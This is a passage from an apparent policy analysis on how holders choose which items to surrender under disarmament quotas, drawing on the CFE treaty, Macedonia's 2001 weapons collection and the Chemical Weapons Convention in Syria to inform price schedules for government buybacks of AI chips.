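A New South Wales hunter who must give up two of six guns will choose the two cheapest. States had the same choice under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in November 1990. The treaty limited how many tanks, artillery pieces and aircraft they could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. They had to destroy most of the excess without compensation, and each state decided which weapons to destroy.

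The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that was then falling apart, signed the treaty. NATO wanted to end the East's large lead in numbers, so that neither side could launch a surprise invasion. The treaty set equal ceilings for the two groups in five categories of weapons. Just before signing, the states exchanged lists of everything they held, and the number to destroy was roughly the amount by which the listed holdings exceeded the ceiling.

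| Category | Ceiling for each group | NATO held | NATO to destroy | East held | East to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

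These figures come from *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an American history of the treaty. NATO's obligations are larger than the difference between its holdings and the group ceiling because its members chose national limits that added up to less than that ceiling. The states had from July 1992 to November 1995 to finish their reductions.

### What counted as a tank

The treaty counted as a battle tank any armored vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 metric tons and had a gun of at least 75 millimeters in a fully rotating turret. Age and condition made no difference, so an American M-47, a design from the early 1950s, counted the same as a new tank.

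Because a weapon counted toward the quota only if it met the treaty's definition, the two sides argued for months over how heavy a vehicle had to be to count as a tank. *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate report on the treaty, reports that NATO first proposed a minimum of 26 tons and then 20, while the East wanted to include everything above 16. A high threshold would have left out some light tanks, which a state could then have kept or built without limit. The treaty also let states convert many models of attack helicopter to support roles, after which they no longer counted.

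The negotiators did divide one category more finely. Of the 30,000 armored combat vehicles each group could keep, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or a more heavily armed type, and no more than 1,500 could be of that more heavily armed type. The rest had to be personnel carriers, which had only light guns. This stopped a state from destroying all its personnel carriers and filling the whole quota with better-armed vehicles, but it could still destroy the oldest vehicles of each type.

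### What NATO gave up

NATO had to destroy about 12,000 ground weapons. By the Senate report's count, about 10,000 of them had belonged to East Germany, whose army's equipment passed to the Federal Republic when Germany reunified in October 1990. NATO could therefore meet about five-sixths of its obligation with weapons it had just acquired. The German army had presumably never planned to rely on most of this Soviet-designed equipment.

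The United States avoided destroying any of its own weapons because the treaty let a state transfer weapons to an ally, along with the obligation to destroy an equal number. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1993) reports that the United States gave 1,993 tanks, 636 armored combat vehicles and 180 artillery pieces to Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The recipients were to destroy older weapons and keep the more modern American ones. Germany, the Netherlands and Italy made similar transfers, which brought the alliance's total to about 4,200 weapons.

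Suppose one country is ten tanks over its limit and all its tanks are fairly modern, while an ally is exactly at its limit and has many tanks from the 1950s. If the first country acts alone, it has to destroy ten modern tanks. If it gives them to the ally instead, the ally has to destroy ten tanks and can choose its oldest. The alliance loses ten tanks either way, but allowing transfers strengthens adverse selection because the alliance can choose the worst ten from both countries' tanks instead of only the first country's.

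The Americans did destroy about 640 M-47s, nearly all of them in Italy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) explains that they did so by choice, since the transfers had already covered the country's obligations. The Defense Department had hired a contractor to scrap the tanks, so almost all of this destruction would have happened without the treaty. The department later agreed to pay $1 million more to have the work finished by the treaty's first deadline, in November 1993.

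The recipients may not have kept their side of the bargain. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993) cited British and American defense experts who said that Greece and Turkey were apparently not destroying old weapons as the new ones arrived. According to think tank figures in the article, Greece had 1,879 tanks when the transfers began and had received another 916, an increase of almost half. Three months later, the British government gave lower numbers in a written parliamentary answer, which said that Greece had received 843 tanks and Turkey 837 (Hansard, 1993).

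Recipients had until November 1995 to get down to their limits, so the criticism came early. Every NATO member met that deadline. But Block also quotes a NATO source who said the transfers "will significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability". That could be true even if Turkey destroyed one old tank for each new one, as the treaty required.

Ceilings also encourage this kind of upgrade after the reductions end. Once a state reaches its limit, it can add a new tank only by getting rid of another, and it will naturally choose the worst one. The average quality of its tanks rises while the number stays the same.

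### The move east of the Urals

The Soviet Union had a much larger excess than NATO, and it moved most of it out of the treaty area before the count. The treaty applied only to weapons west of the Urals, and only from the date of signature. In the two years before signature, the Soviet army legally moved 16,460 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals.

The effect on the Soviet obligation was very large. The table compares Moscow's own figures for Soviet ground weapons in Europe with the limits it accepted in 1990.

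| | July 1988 | November 1990 | Soviet limit | Excess over the limit, 1988 | Excess over the limit, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 13,150 | 28,430 | 7,544 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 13,175 | 29,225 | 653 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 20,000 | 37,800 | 9,348 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 46,325 | 95,455 | 17,545 |

Soviet ground weapons in Europe fell by 55%, but the excess over the treaty limit fell by 82% because the limit stayed fixed. The obligation to reduce artillery almost disappeared. The move accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in holdings. Most of the rest was probably equipment that the Soviet Union had already destroyed, converted or exported.

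American officials told the Senate in 1990 to expect the destruction of about 100,000 Soviet weapons. A year later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put the number at about 23,000, including aircraft and some weapons added in a later settlement. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the cuts proposed when negotiations began would have removed about 60% of the Warsaw Pact's weapons in Europe and 10% of NATO's. The treaty as signed required cuts of 31% and 15%. The transfer of East German equipment to NATO's side explains part of that change, but the early withdrawals explain much more.

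Avoiding the treaty was only one reason for the move. The committee also mentioned cuts that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced on his own initiative and agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Germany. It thought the West should be pleased that the weapons were gone, even though they had not been destroyed, and that the only practical alternative would have been to finish the negotiations sooner.

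I would be misleading to treat the whole move as a failure, because the treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack in Europe.

A tank stored beyond the Urals would take months to bring back, crew and send into battle, as NATO's commander told the committee. Moving AI chips abroad would not reduce their danger in the same way, since they would work just as fast there.

Moscow also tried to keep 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 1,725 armored combat vehicles out of the treaty's count by assigning them to the navy's infantry and coastal defense forces and claiming that the treaty didn't cover naval units. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and several, including the United States, refused to ratify the treaty until the Soviet Union gave way.

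### How the dispute ended

The two sides settled in June 1991. The Soviet Union made a legally binding promise to count the naval weapons and to reduce its forces by an equal number. Half of the tanks and artillery pieces would come from inside the treaty area and half from east of the Urals. The Soviet Union planned to convert 753 of the armored vehicles into a version that the treaty didn't limit.

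The Soviet Union made only a political promise about the weapons it had already moved. It would destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armored combat vehicles, about a quarter of the total, and would not store the rest in a way that allowed their quick return. Foreign inspectors had no right to visit the storage and destruction sites, so the Soviet Union agreed to leave the destroyed weapons where satellites could see them.

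Russia inherited this promise and was slow to carry it out. Shortly before the deadline at the end of 1995, a Russian general announced that Russia couldn't afford to finish on time. He added that the weapons it still had to destroy were no threat, because years of bad weather and neglect had ruined them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may well have been right about many of them. The other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to show the rusting tanks with their hatches and engine covers open.

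Other Eastern states found another way to lower their obligations. The treaty exempted weapons awaiting export, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria raised their export plans sharply in the three months after signing. Czechoslovakia planned to sell about 5,560 items, including some 300 T-72 tanks for Syria. States can sell only the weapons that still have buyers, so the ones left to destroy are those nobody wants.

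### Counting wrecks

After the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, eight successor states had to divide its obligations. GAO found in November 1993 that the numbers they declared fell 3,469 ground weapons short of the Soviet total. Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war and wanted credit for tanks destroyed in combat, which the treaty didn't allow. Departing Russian troops had also left behind equipment fit only for scrap, and *Reduction Years* reports that the new states in the Caucasus were reluctant to declare it.

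They didn't want the wrecks, even though wrecks would have been the easiest things to destroy, because a wreck doesn't help a state get under a ceiling. A state that is 50 tanks over its limit and declares ten wrecks is now 60 over. It can destroy the wrecks, but it still has to destroy another 50 tanks and pay for the extra work. If the treaty had instead required each state to destroy 50 tanks, however many it held, the state could have counted the ten wrecks toward the 50 and kept ten more working tanks.

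Even a simple count was hard to check. States had to lay out each destroyed tank as a complete set, with the hull, turret and main gun together, so that nobody could pass off spare parts as a tank. One country claimed to have destroyed 60 tanks but properly displayed the remains of only 39. Another displayed parts from 43 tanks in a way that left inspectors unable to tell whether they came from whole vehicles. The American government expected to spend over $134 million on the treaty in three years, and its inspectors saw almost every weapon that the former Warsaw Pact states destroyed.

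### Operation Essential Harvest

In 2001, ethnic Albanian rebels calling themselves the National Liberation Army fought government forces in Macedonia for about six months. Under a peace agreement reached in August, the government promised the Albanian minority more rights, and the rebels agreed to disband and hand over weapons to NATO troops. NATO called the collection Operation Essential Harvest and allowed 30 days for it.

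NATO set a target of collecting 3,300 weapons from the rebels. Macedonian officials said this was far too low and claimed the rebels had 60,000 or even 85,000, while the rebels reportedly admitted to little more than 2,000. The officials had reason to overstate the number, because a high figure would make the rebels look as if they were cheating, and the rebels had reason to understate it so they could keep more weapons. The rebels probably had several thousand fighters at most, so the highest estimates may have included guns in ordinary homes.

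By the end of September, NATO had collected 3,875 weapons, 17% more than the target. By its count, these were 3,210 assault rifles, 483 machine guns, 161 mortars and anti-tank weapons, 17 air defense systems and four tanks or armored personnel carriers.

The rebels' own figure must have been too low, unless they obtained more weapons to hand in. The operation collected less than 5% of their weapons if they had 85,000, and more than three-quarters if they had 5,000. The estimates for Macedonia differed by a factor of about 40, compared with about four for New Zealand's banned guns.

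Reports also conflicted on the quality of the weapons. Macedonian critics mocked the operation as a "museum harvest" because so many of the guns looked old, but NATO officers rejected that description. The list of weapon types doesn't show who was right. It includes some heavy weapons that a rebel army would be reluctant to give up, but an assault rifle on the list could be 40 years old or nearly new.

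A fixed target made old guns more useful to the rebels than a ceiling would have. Any rifle that met NATO's definition counted toward the 3,300, so a commander could hand in a worn-out rifle and keep a better one. He could also have bought cheap rifles to hand in, since looters had emptied army depots in neighboring Albania in 1997 and hundreds of thousands of weapons had spread across the region. The target gave rebels a reason to do this, but there is no good evidence of how often they did.

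The collection was still useful politically. Macedonia's parliament took up the promised constitutional changes in stages as NATO collected each third of the target, so each side could see whether the other was keeping its word. Parliament approved the changes in November, and the country did not return to full-scale war. This exchange required a number that both sides could accept and NATO could count within a month, and a dispute about the value of each rifle might have wrecked the agreement.

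### Is a count good enough?

The European treaty arguably worked well even though states destroyed their worst weapons first. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 items. Before the talks, the Warsaw Pact had about 2.7 times as many treaty-limited weapons in Europe as NATO. With a gap that large, the East could not meet its obligations by giving up only a few thousand obsolete weapons, particularly in tanks, where it had to give up 40% of what it declared.

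Old weapons can also matter in a long war. Since 2022, Russia has taken tanks designed in the 1950s and 1960s out of storage to fight in Ukraine. Even a tank that NATO's planners would have dismissed in 1990 can serve as a mobile gun, so destroying such tanks did remove some capability.

However, the treaty was only partly responsible for the totals. States were also cutting their armies because the Cold War had ended and they were short of money. By November 1995, the United States had 1,254 tanks in the treaty area, less than a third of the 4,006 it was allowed, so the limit can't have been the reason for the cut.

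The stronger argument for counting items is that a quality index would have been harder to negotiate and verify. The negotiators took over a year to agree on what a tank was. With an index, they would also have had to agree on how many old tanks equal one new one, and do the same for dozens of models of tanks, guns and aircraft. Each state would have argued for low scores for its own weapons when the treaty set its limits, and for high scores when it destroyed them. Inspectors would have had to check engines and gun sights as well as count hulls.

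Negotiators can get some of the benefit of an index by counting smaller groups separately, as the European treaty did with armored combat vehicles. The Chemical Weapons Convention also set the order in which states had to destroy different categories. Neither method requires scoring each item, though holders can still choose the worst items within each group.

A ceiling also gives more information than a target. If the declarations are honest and complete, everyone knows how many items are left after the reductions, as they did for tanks west of the Urals. NATO's count in Macedonia showed how many weapons had been handed in, but nobody knew how many remained. Neither kind of quota shows how good the remaining items are.

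A quota counted in items lets the holder choose which items to give up. If a government required the fictional owner of 1,000 AI chips to surrender 600 of them, the owner would hand in the failed H100s, the V100s and the A100s, as it did when offered $5,000 each.

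## Declared stockpiles and order of destruction: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gives holders less choice than the European arms treaty did. Members must destroy all their chemical weapons, so nobody can lawfully keep the best ones. But destruction takes years, and a holder would like to destroy its most useful weapons last, because until then it could still use them or withdraw from the treaty with 90 days' notice. The treaty limits such delay by dividing the weapons into categories and setting a timetable for each.

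### The declaration

The timetable depends on knowing what each state holds. Article III of the Convention gives a new member 30 days to declare all its chemical weapons and their locations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty.

The detailed rules, in an annex, OPCW's *A. Declarations*, require the state to give each storage site's coordinates, a map of its bunkers, the weight of each chemical, and the number and type of shells or containers. The state must also report large transfers since 1946 and name the other country involved. If the supplier reports a shipment and the recipient doesn't, inspectors know that something may be missing.

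Once a state has declared a site, it can't move weapons out except to destroy them. It may maintain them, but it may not replace the chemical inside a shell or the shell itself. This stops a state from declaring fresh weapons and then swapping them for old ones. Inspectors check the quantities soon after the declaration and can seal the stocks while they count.

### Three categories

| Category | What it contains | How the annex measures it | When the state must destroy it |
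|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on the chemicals of greatest concern, such as nerve agents and mustard agent | No measure stated, but weight in practice | In four steps over ten years |
| 2 | Weapons based on other toxic chemicals, such as phosgene | Weight of the chemicals | In equal annual amounts, by the end of year five |
| 3 | Empty munitions and special equipment | Munitions by the volume they can hold, equipment by number of items | In equal annual amounts, by the end of year five |

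Each category of chemical weapon has its own destruction timetable, so nobody has to decide how many empty shells equal a tonne of sarin, a nerve agent. A state with 10,000 empty shells and 100 tonnes of sarin has to make progress on both, and destroying the shells doesn't reduce the amount of sarin it has to destroy.

The annex also closes some loopholes between categories. A mixture belongs in the category of its most toxic ingredient, so diluting sarin with a milder chemical doesn't move it out of Category 1. Binary weapons keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until use. One of the two may be an ordinary industrial chemical that is easy to replace, so a state could destroy that one and claim to have disarmed. To prevent this, the annex bases the quota on the "key component" and requires the state to destroy the matching amount of the other.

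The Category 1 deadlines run from the date the treaty took effect. The first column of the table gives the treaty's wording, and the last two show when the United States and Russia, which held by far the largest stockpiles, reached each step.

| Category 1 weapons to destroy | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not less than 1 per cent" | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| "Not less than 20 per cent" | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
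| "Not less than 45 per cent" | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| "All" | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

The annex bases this order on a principle called "levelling out". Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, a gap of 12,000 tonnes. If each had destroyed 45% on time, Russia would have had 22,000 tonnes left and the United States 15,400, a gap of 6,600. Destroying equal percentages therefore narrows the gap without requiring either side to disarm first.

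### What a holder can still leave until last

The treaty lets states finish destroying their less dangerous weapons first. After five years, a state that is exactly on schedule has destroyed all its Category 2 and 3 weapons but still has 80% of its Category 1 weapons. A practical reason for this is that a state can crush empty shells with ordinary machinery but needs a purpose-built plant to destroy nerve agents safely. The rules do require some early progress on Category 1, which a target for the total number of weapons destroyed would not.

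The Convention's rules also don't rank the weapons within Category 1. Suppose a state has 500 tonnes of mustard agent, which causes severe blisters and lung damage, and 500 tonnes of nerve agent, which is much more lethal. It must destroy a total of 10 tonnes within three years, 200 within five and 450 within seven. It can meet all three deadlines with mustard agent and keep all its nerve agent until the last three years of the schedule. If nerve agents were a separate category with the same percentages, it would have to destroy 225 tonnes of them by year seven.

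Russia started with its blister agents. Its first plant, at Gorny, opened in December 2002 and destroyed mustard agent and lewisite, although about four-fifths of the Russian stockpile was nerve agent. It didn't begin destroying nerve agents on a large scale until 2006. A state that wanted to keep its best weapons would be expected to choose this order, but Russia may have simply started with the easier work. The agents at Gorny were in large tanks, and it is easier to drain a tank than to take apart thousands of filled shells.

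Weight is also a crude measure of quality. A state must declare the purity of chemicals stored in bulk if it is known, but the destruction percentages don't depend on purity. A tonne of sarin that has partly broken down in storage counts the same as a fresh tonne. For binary weapons, the annex treats the components as if they would react with a 100% yield. This is like crediting an AI chip at its rated performance, whatever its condition.

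### Delays

A state that fell behind could ask for more time, but an extension for one step didn't reduce the total it had to destroy by the next. The annex also set an absolute limit of 15 years, which expired in April 2012. The United States and Russia missed it, and the other members let them continue destroying their stockpiles under extra reporting and inspections.

The American delays came mainly from limits on where and how the army could destroy the weapons, not from a wish to keep useful ones. The stockpile was spread over nine sites, and Congress had banned moving chemical weapons between them, so the army had to build a plant at each one. By early 2012 it had destroyed about 90% of the stockpile. The rest was in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had opposed incineration and Congress had told the army to look for other methods. The Kentucky plant destroyed the last weapon in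 the stockpile in July 2023.

That completed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared by then, 72,304 tonnes in total according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). It is hard to say how much the order of destruction contributed. The United States and Russia had already decided to give up chemical weapons, and the old munitions were dangerous and expensive to store. An owner who wants to get rid of everything has little reason to hold back the best items, so their programs were not a severe test of the rules. Syria was a harder case, because its government was still using chemical weapons.

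### What Syria declared in 2013

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Under pressure from abroad, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month. It submitted its declaration on 24 October (B2, 2013, *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons*), ten days after the treaty took effect for Syria and within the 30 days allowed.

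Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites (Al-Bab, 2025) and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The OPCW had already adopted an accelerated program for Syria, which it described in a letter published by the UN (2013). Other countries helped remove the declared chemicals in 2014 and later destroyed them. Because the whole declared stock left the country within months, Syria had little chance to benefit from choosing the order.

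Syria's chemical disarmament was a complete success by the treaty's usual measure. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Al-Bab notes that some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

The inspectors didn't accept the declaration as complete, however. From 2014 a special team compared it with evidence from site visits and other sources, and drew up a list of issues to resolve, which grew to 26. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024. The OPCW considers only seven of the issues resolved, and says the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared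 or unverified agents and munitions.

The strongest early evidence that Syria had undeclared chemical weapons was the sarin attack by government forces on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. The government had either hidden some of its stock in 2013 or made more since. Either way, it had a usable weapon that the destruction figures did not include.

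The government could also slow the investigation down. In 2021 the OPCW proposed holding talks in Damascus in May. Syria replied in August and suggested October, then refused a visa to one member of the team, who had visited many times over the previous seven years (Al-Bab, 2021). The treaty's members had suspended Syria's voting rights that April, but the inspectors still didn't get the answers they wanted.

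### What turned up after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Besides the 26 declared sites, the OPCW already had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the program. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025. They took samples, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons and collected documents, including 34 sealed boxes of them handed over on one day in January 2026.

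These methods worked best in combination. In August 2025 inspectors sampled some decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples from the barrels in January 2026 showed a second agent. By May the OPCW thought at least four of the places it had visited might have belonged in the declaration. It had begun in March to reassess the whole program and make a complete inventory, according to OPCW (2026).

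The largest find came in May, over twelve and a half years after Syria submitted its declaration, when a team visiting undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said the team had found over 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it (Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*).

In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to the declaration. In August it destroyed 42 of the bombs under OPCW supervision. All 42 were empty, so they belonged in Category 3, though the UN's disarmament chief called their destruction a "significant development" (RTHK, 2026). The search continued in November 2026, when the head of the OPCW said a team had just identified more equipment probably connected with making or using the weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat,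 *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد*, 2026).

Some of the hidden items were types that the Assad government had used in attacks. The rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. The bombs matched those dropped in two 2017 attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. This fits the idea that a holder leaves its most useful weapons out of a declaration.

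But the Syrian government had another reason to hide the weapons. It denied responsibility for the Ghouta attack, and declaring the type of rocket used there would have been close to a confession. It did declare 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so it gave up a lot of capability. We can't tell whether the hidden weapons were better than the declared ones without a full inventory of both.

The OPCW's own team reported the munitions, and its doubts about the declaration went back to 2014. Russia, which had supported Assad, nevertheless told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame and that the evidence needed careful checking, according to the UN. The new government also had something to gain from exposing its predecessor's weapons. Syria got its voting rights back in July, a day after the United States announced it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors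 of terrorism (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)).

### Why omissions are hard to find

The annex says that inspections of a declaration should confirm its "accuracy". Inspectors can do this fairly easily for declared weapons, because they have the coordinates and can go and count them. To confirm that a declaration is complete, they would have to show that there are no other weapons anywhere in the country.

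The Syrian search shows roughly how much the effort differs. Inspectors visited a little over 20 suspected places in about 14 months, including a break of several weeks when a regional war forced them to leave. At that pace, visiting 100 would take about six years, even with the government's help. Roughly one in five of the places they visited looked as if it should have been declared. That share may be lower among the rest if inspectors went to the most promising places first, but the list of suspected places may also be incomplete.

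Evidence also disappears over time. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and some sites are damaged or mined. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. The strikes may have destroyed some weapons, but they made it harder to establish what had been there. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after somebody reported them to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador told *Arms Control Today* that he didn't believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible.

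A strict order of destruction may make states more tempted to omit weapons from their declarations. A state in the European arms treaty could legally keep thousands of modern tanks, so it had little reason to hide them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that wants to keep any weapon permanently has to leave it out of the declaration. Hiding weapons is risky and takes effort, so a state has most reason to hide the ones it values most. The rules limit adverse selection among declared weapons, but the state can still choose which weapons to declare.

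Leaving weapons out of the declaration also distorts the destruction percentages. Suppose the state with 500 tonnes each of mustard and nerve agent hides 50 tonnes of nerve agent and declares the other 950. Its 45% quota falls from 450 tonnes to 427.5. After ten years it can prove that it has destroyed 100% of its declared stockpile while still holding 50 tonnes of its most lethal agent.

Syria's hidden chemical weapons capability became obvious when its forces used sarin in 2017. But an owner who left 1,000 H100s out of a chip register could train a prohibited model on them without a comparable public event exposing the omission.

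## Price schedules for AI chips

The arms treaties mostly required states to destroy weapons without payment, but a government that buys AI chips can influence which ones owners give up by paying more for some than for others. At a flat price, the owner of the fictional 1,000-board fleet gave up its least valuable boards first, and the government had to spend $41 million to get them all. Buying the whole fleet costs much less if the government pays by computing capacity or by chip model.

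### Paying by capacity

Suppose the government pays $18,000 for each working H100-equivalent. The owner would receive about $2,300 for a V100 it values at $300, about $5,800 for an A100 it values at $4,000, $18,000 for an H100 it values at $20,000, and about $41,400 for a B200 it values at $40,000. It therefore sells all of these boards except the H100s.

| Price rule | Working boards handed in | Capacity removed (H100-equivalents) | Total paid | Paid per H100-equivalent |
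|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 per H100-equivalent | V100s, A100s, B200s | 467 (65%) | $8.4 million | $18,000 |
| Just over $20,000 per H100-equivalent | all | 717 (100%) | $14.3 million | $20,000 |
| Separate prices, 5% above each model's value | all | 717 (100%) | $12.9 million | $18,000 |

If the government pays per H100-equivalent, the owner sells its B200s before its H100s, because it values a B200 at $17,400 per H100-equivalent and an H100 at $20,000. At a flat price, it would sell the H100s first. Owners keep the chips they value most per unit of whatever the government pays for. The 250 H100s left over could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in about 47 days, compared with 16 for the whole fleet.

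Paying a separate price for each chip model costs about $18,000 per H100-equivalent on average, the same as a single rate of $18,000, which brings in no H100s. The single rate overpays for V100s and A100s, and the extra money doesn't make the owner any more willing to surrender an H100.

The single rate would also attract dealers. A dealer could buy nine V100s for $540, at the batch price of $60 each that Cao and colleagues found, and surrender them to the government for about $21,000, enough to buy a second-hand H100. Somebody building a secret cluster could fund it this way. A separate price of $315 for a V100 would reduce the profit but not eliminate it.

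However, separate prices work only if officials know roughly what each model is worth. If they offered $21,000 for an H100 and its value to the owner then rose to $22,000, the owner would keep all 250 H100s, or 35% of the fleet's capacity. Officials could tie the list to a resale index, but an owner with a profitable rental contract may want more than the resale price. The program could also push up the resale prices in the index. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a book chapter on programs that bought out fishing boats and licenses, warns that the official price can become a floor for the second-hand market.

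### Which measure of capacity to use

Scher and colleagues measure capacity in operations per second because they think speed matters more for training than memory or other characteristics do. But buyers also pay for memory. The table shows what the government would pay for each of four chips at a rate that paid $20,000 for an H100.

| Chip | Paid by operations per second | Paid by memory | Second-hand price |
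|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $2,600 | $4,000 | $60 |
| A100, 40 GB | $6,400 | $10,000 | $1,900 |
| A100, 80 GB | $6,400 | $20,000 | $5,800 |
| H100, 80 GB | $20,000 | $20,000 | $18,500 |

A program that pays by operations would pay the same amount for both versions of the A100, about $5,760 each at $18,000 per H100-equivalent. An owner who could get these second-hand prices would surrender the 40 GB version and keep the 80 GB version, which would sell for about $5,800. Among newer chips, the H100 and the H200 contain the same processor die, according to the think tank IFP, but the H200 has more memory, of a more advanced kind. An owner of both would likewise surrender the H100s first.

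Paying by memory creates a larger pricing error, because the program would pay as much for an 80 GB A100 as for an H100, which is more than three times as fast.

Another possible measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that bandwidth is especially important for running models on long inputs or outputs. From the A100 to the B200, speed rose about sevenfold but bandwidth only about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). If the program paid $41,000 for a B200, it would pay about $5,900 for an A100 if it priced chips by speed and about $10,000 if it priced them by bandwidth. The fictional owner values the A100 at only $4,000.

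The choice of metric matters most for chips with an unusual design. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and cut its speed to comply with American export controls. By Tom's Hardware's figures, it performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100 but has 20% more memory and 19% more bandwidth. A schedule would pay about $3,000 for an H20 if it set prices by operations per second, $24,000 if by memory, and $23,900 if by bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the chip generates text up to 20% faster than an H100 on some work, much as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) had predicted before mass production. An owner who used H20s for that work would not sell them for $3,000.

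Leaving H20s with their owners may be acceptable if the aim is to limit the initial training of large models, which depends heavily on speed. It is riskier if developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of the computing time generating answers to learn from. The MIRI draft partly allows for this. It limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory, whichever comes first. The memory limit is meant to prevent training spread across many small clusters. Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit but count as only about two H100-equivalents by speed. More than 80 V100s with 16 GB each also exceed it, but count as only about ten. A government that paid by speed would therefore offer little for some clusters that the same agreement required it to monitor.

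A formula can combine several measures. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes initial weights of 35% for speed, 25% for memory bandwidth, 20% for memory, 15% for the connections between chips and 5% for energy efficiency. If the formula were a weighted average of only speed, bandwidth and memory, with their weights scaled up to total 100%, an H20 would score about 0.74 of an H100 and earn $14,800. That is nearly five times what it would earn by speed alone, so owners would lobby hard over the weights. They would also still keep the chips that are worth the most to them per point of score.

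Connections between chips are particularly hard to price because their value depends on the whole system. Suppose an H100 in a server with fast links is worth $25,000 to its owner, while one with slow links is worth $18,000. If the government pays $20,000 for each, the owner will surrender only the chips with slow links and keep the servers best suited to training. The government could pay extra for chips with fast links, but the owner might then move loose chips into a fast-linked server just before handing it in. It would be safer to pay the extra only for a complete server or rack, and to destroy the switches and cables along with the chips.

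### Differences within one model

Even if H100s have their own price, owners can still choose which H100s to surrender. Suppose the 250 working H100s are worth between $10,000 and $30,000 each to their owner, spread evenly across that range. At a price of $20,000, the owner would surrender only the 125 worth less than that. To get all 250 at one price, the government would have to pay $30,000 each, or $7.5 million for chips worth $5 million to the owner.

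Whether it matters that the owner keeps the more valuable half of the chips depends on why the chips differ in value. If the less valuable chips are merely idle, buying them removes as much capability as buying the others would.

If the values differ because some chips are faulty, the program removes less computing capacity than it appears to. In the extreme case, a chip's value is proportional to the work it can do, and only a $30,000 chip performs at its full rating. The less valuable half of the chips, which owners surrender, would then average 50% of the rating, and the other half would average 83%. Officials would record the removal of half the H100 capacity, but the true share would be 37.5%. The gap is probably much smaller in real fleets, since most chips in a working data center function properly.

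### Tests and broken boards

Officials need to test the chips to tell the two cases apart. Car scrappage programs required cars to run, and New Zealand's assessors graded each gun by its condition. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests making the test optional and treating any untested boat as no better than the worst, which gives owners of good boats a reason to volunteer. A chip program could offer $21,000 for an H100 that passes a test lasting several days and the price of a broken board for any other. The owner of a reliable H100 would take the test, but the owner of one that crashes every few hours probably wouldn't, unless it might pass by luck.

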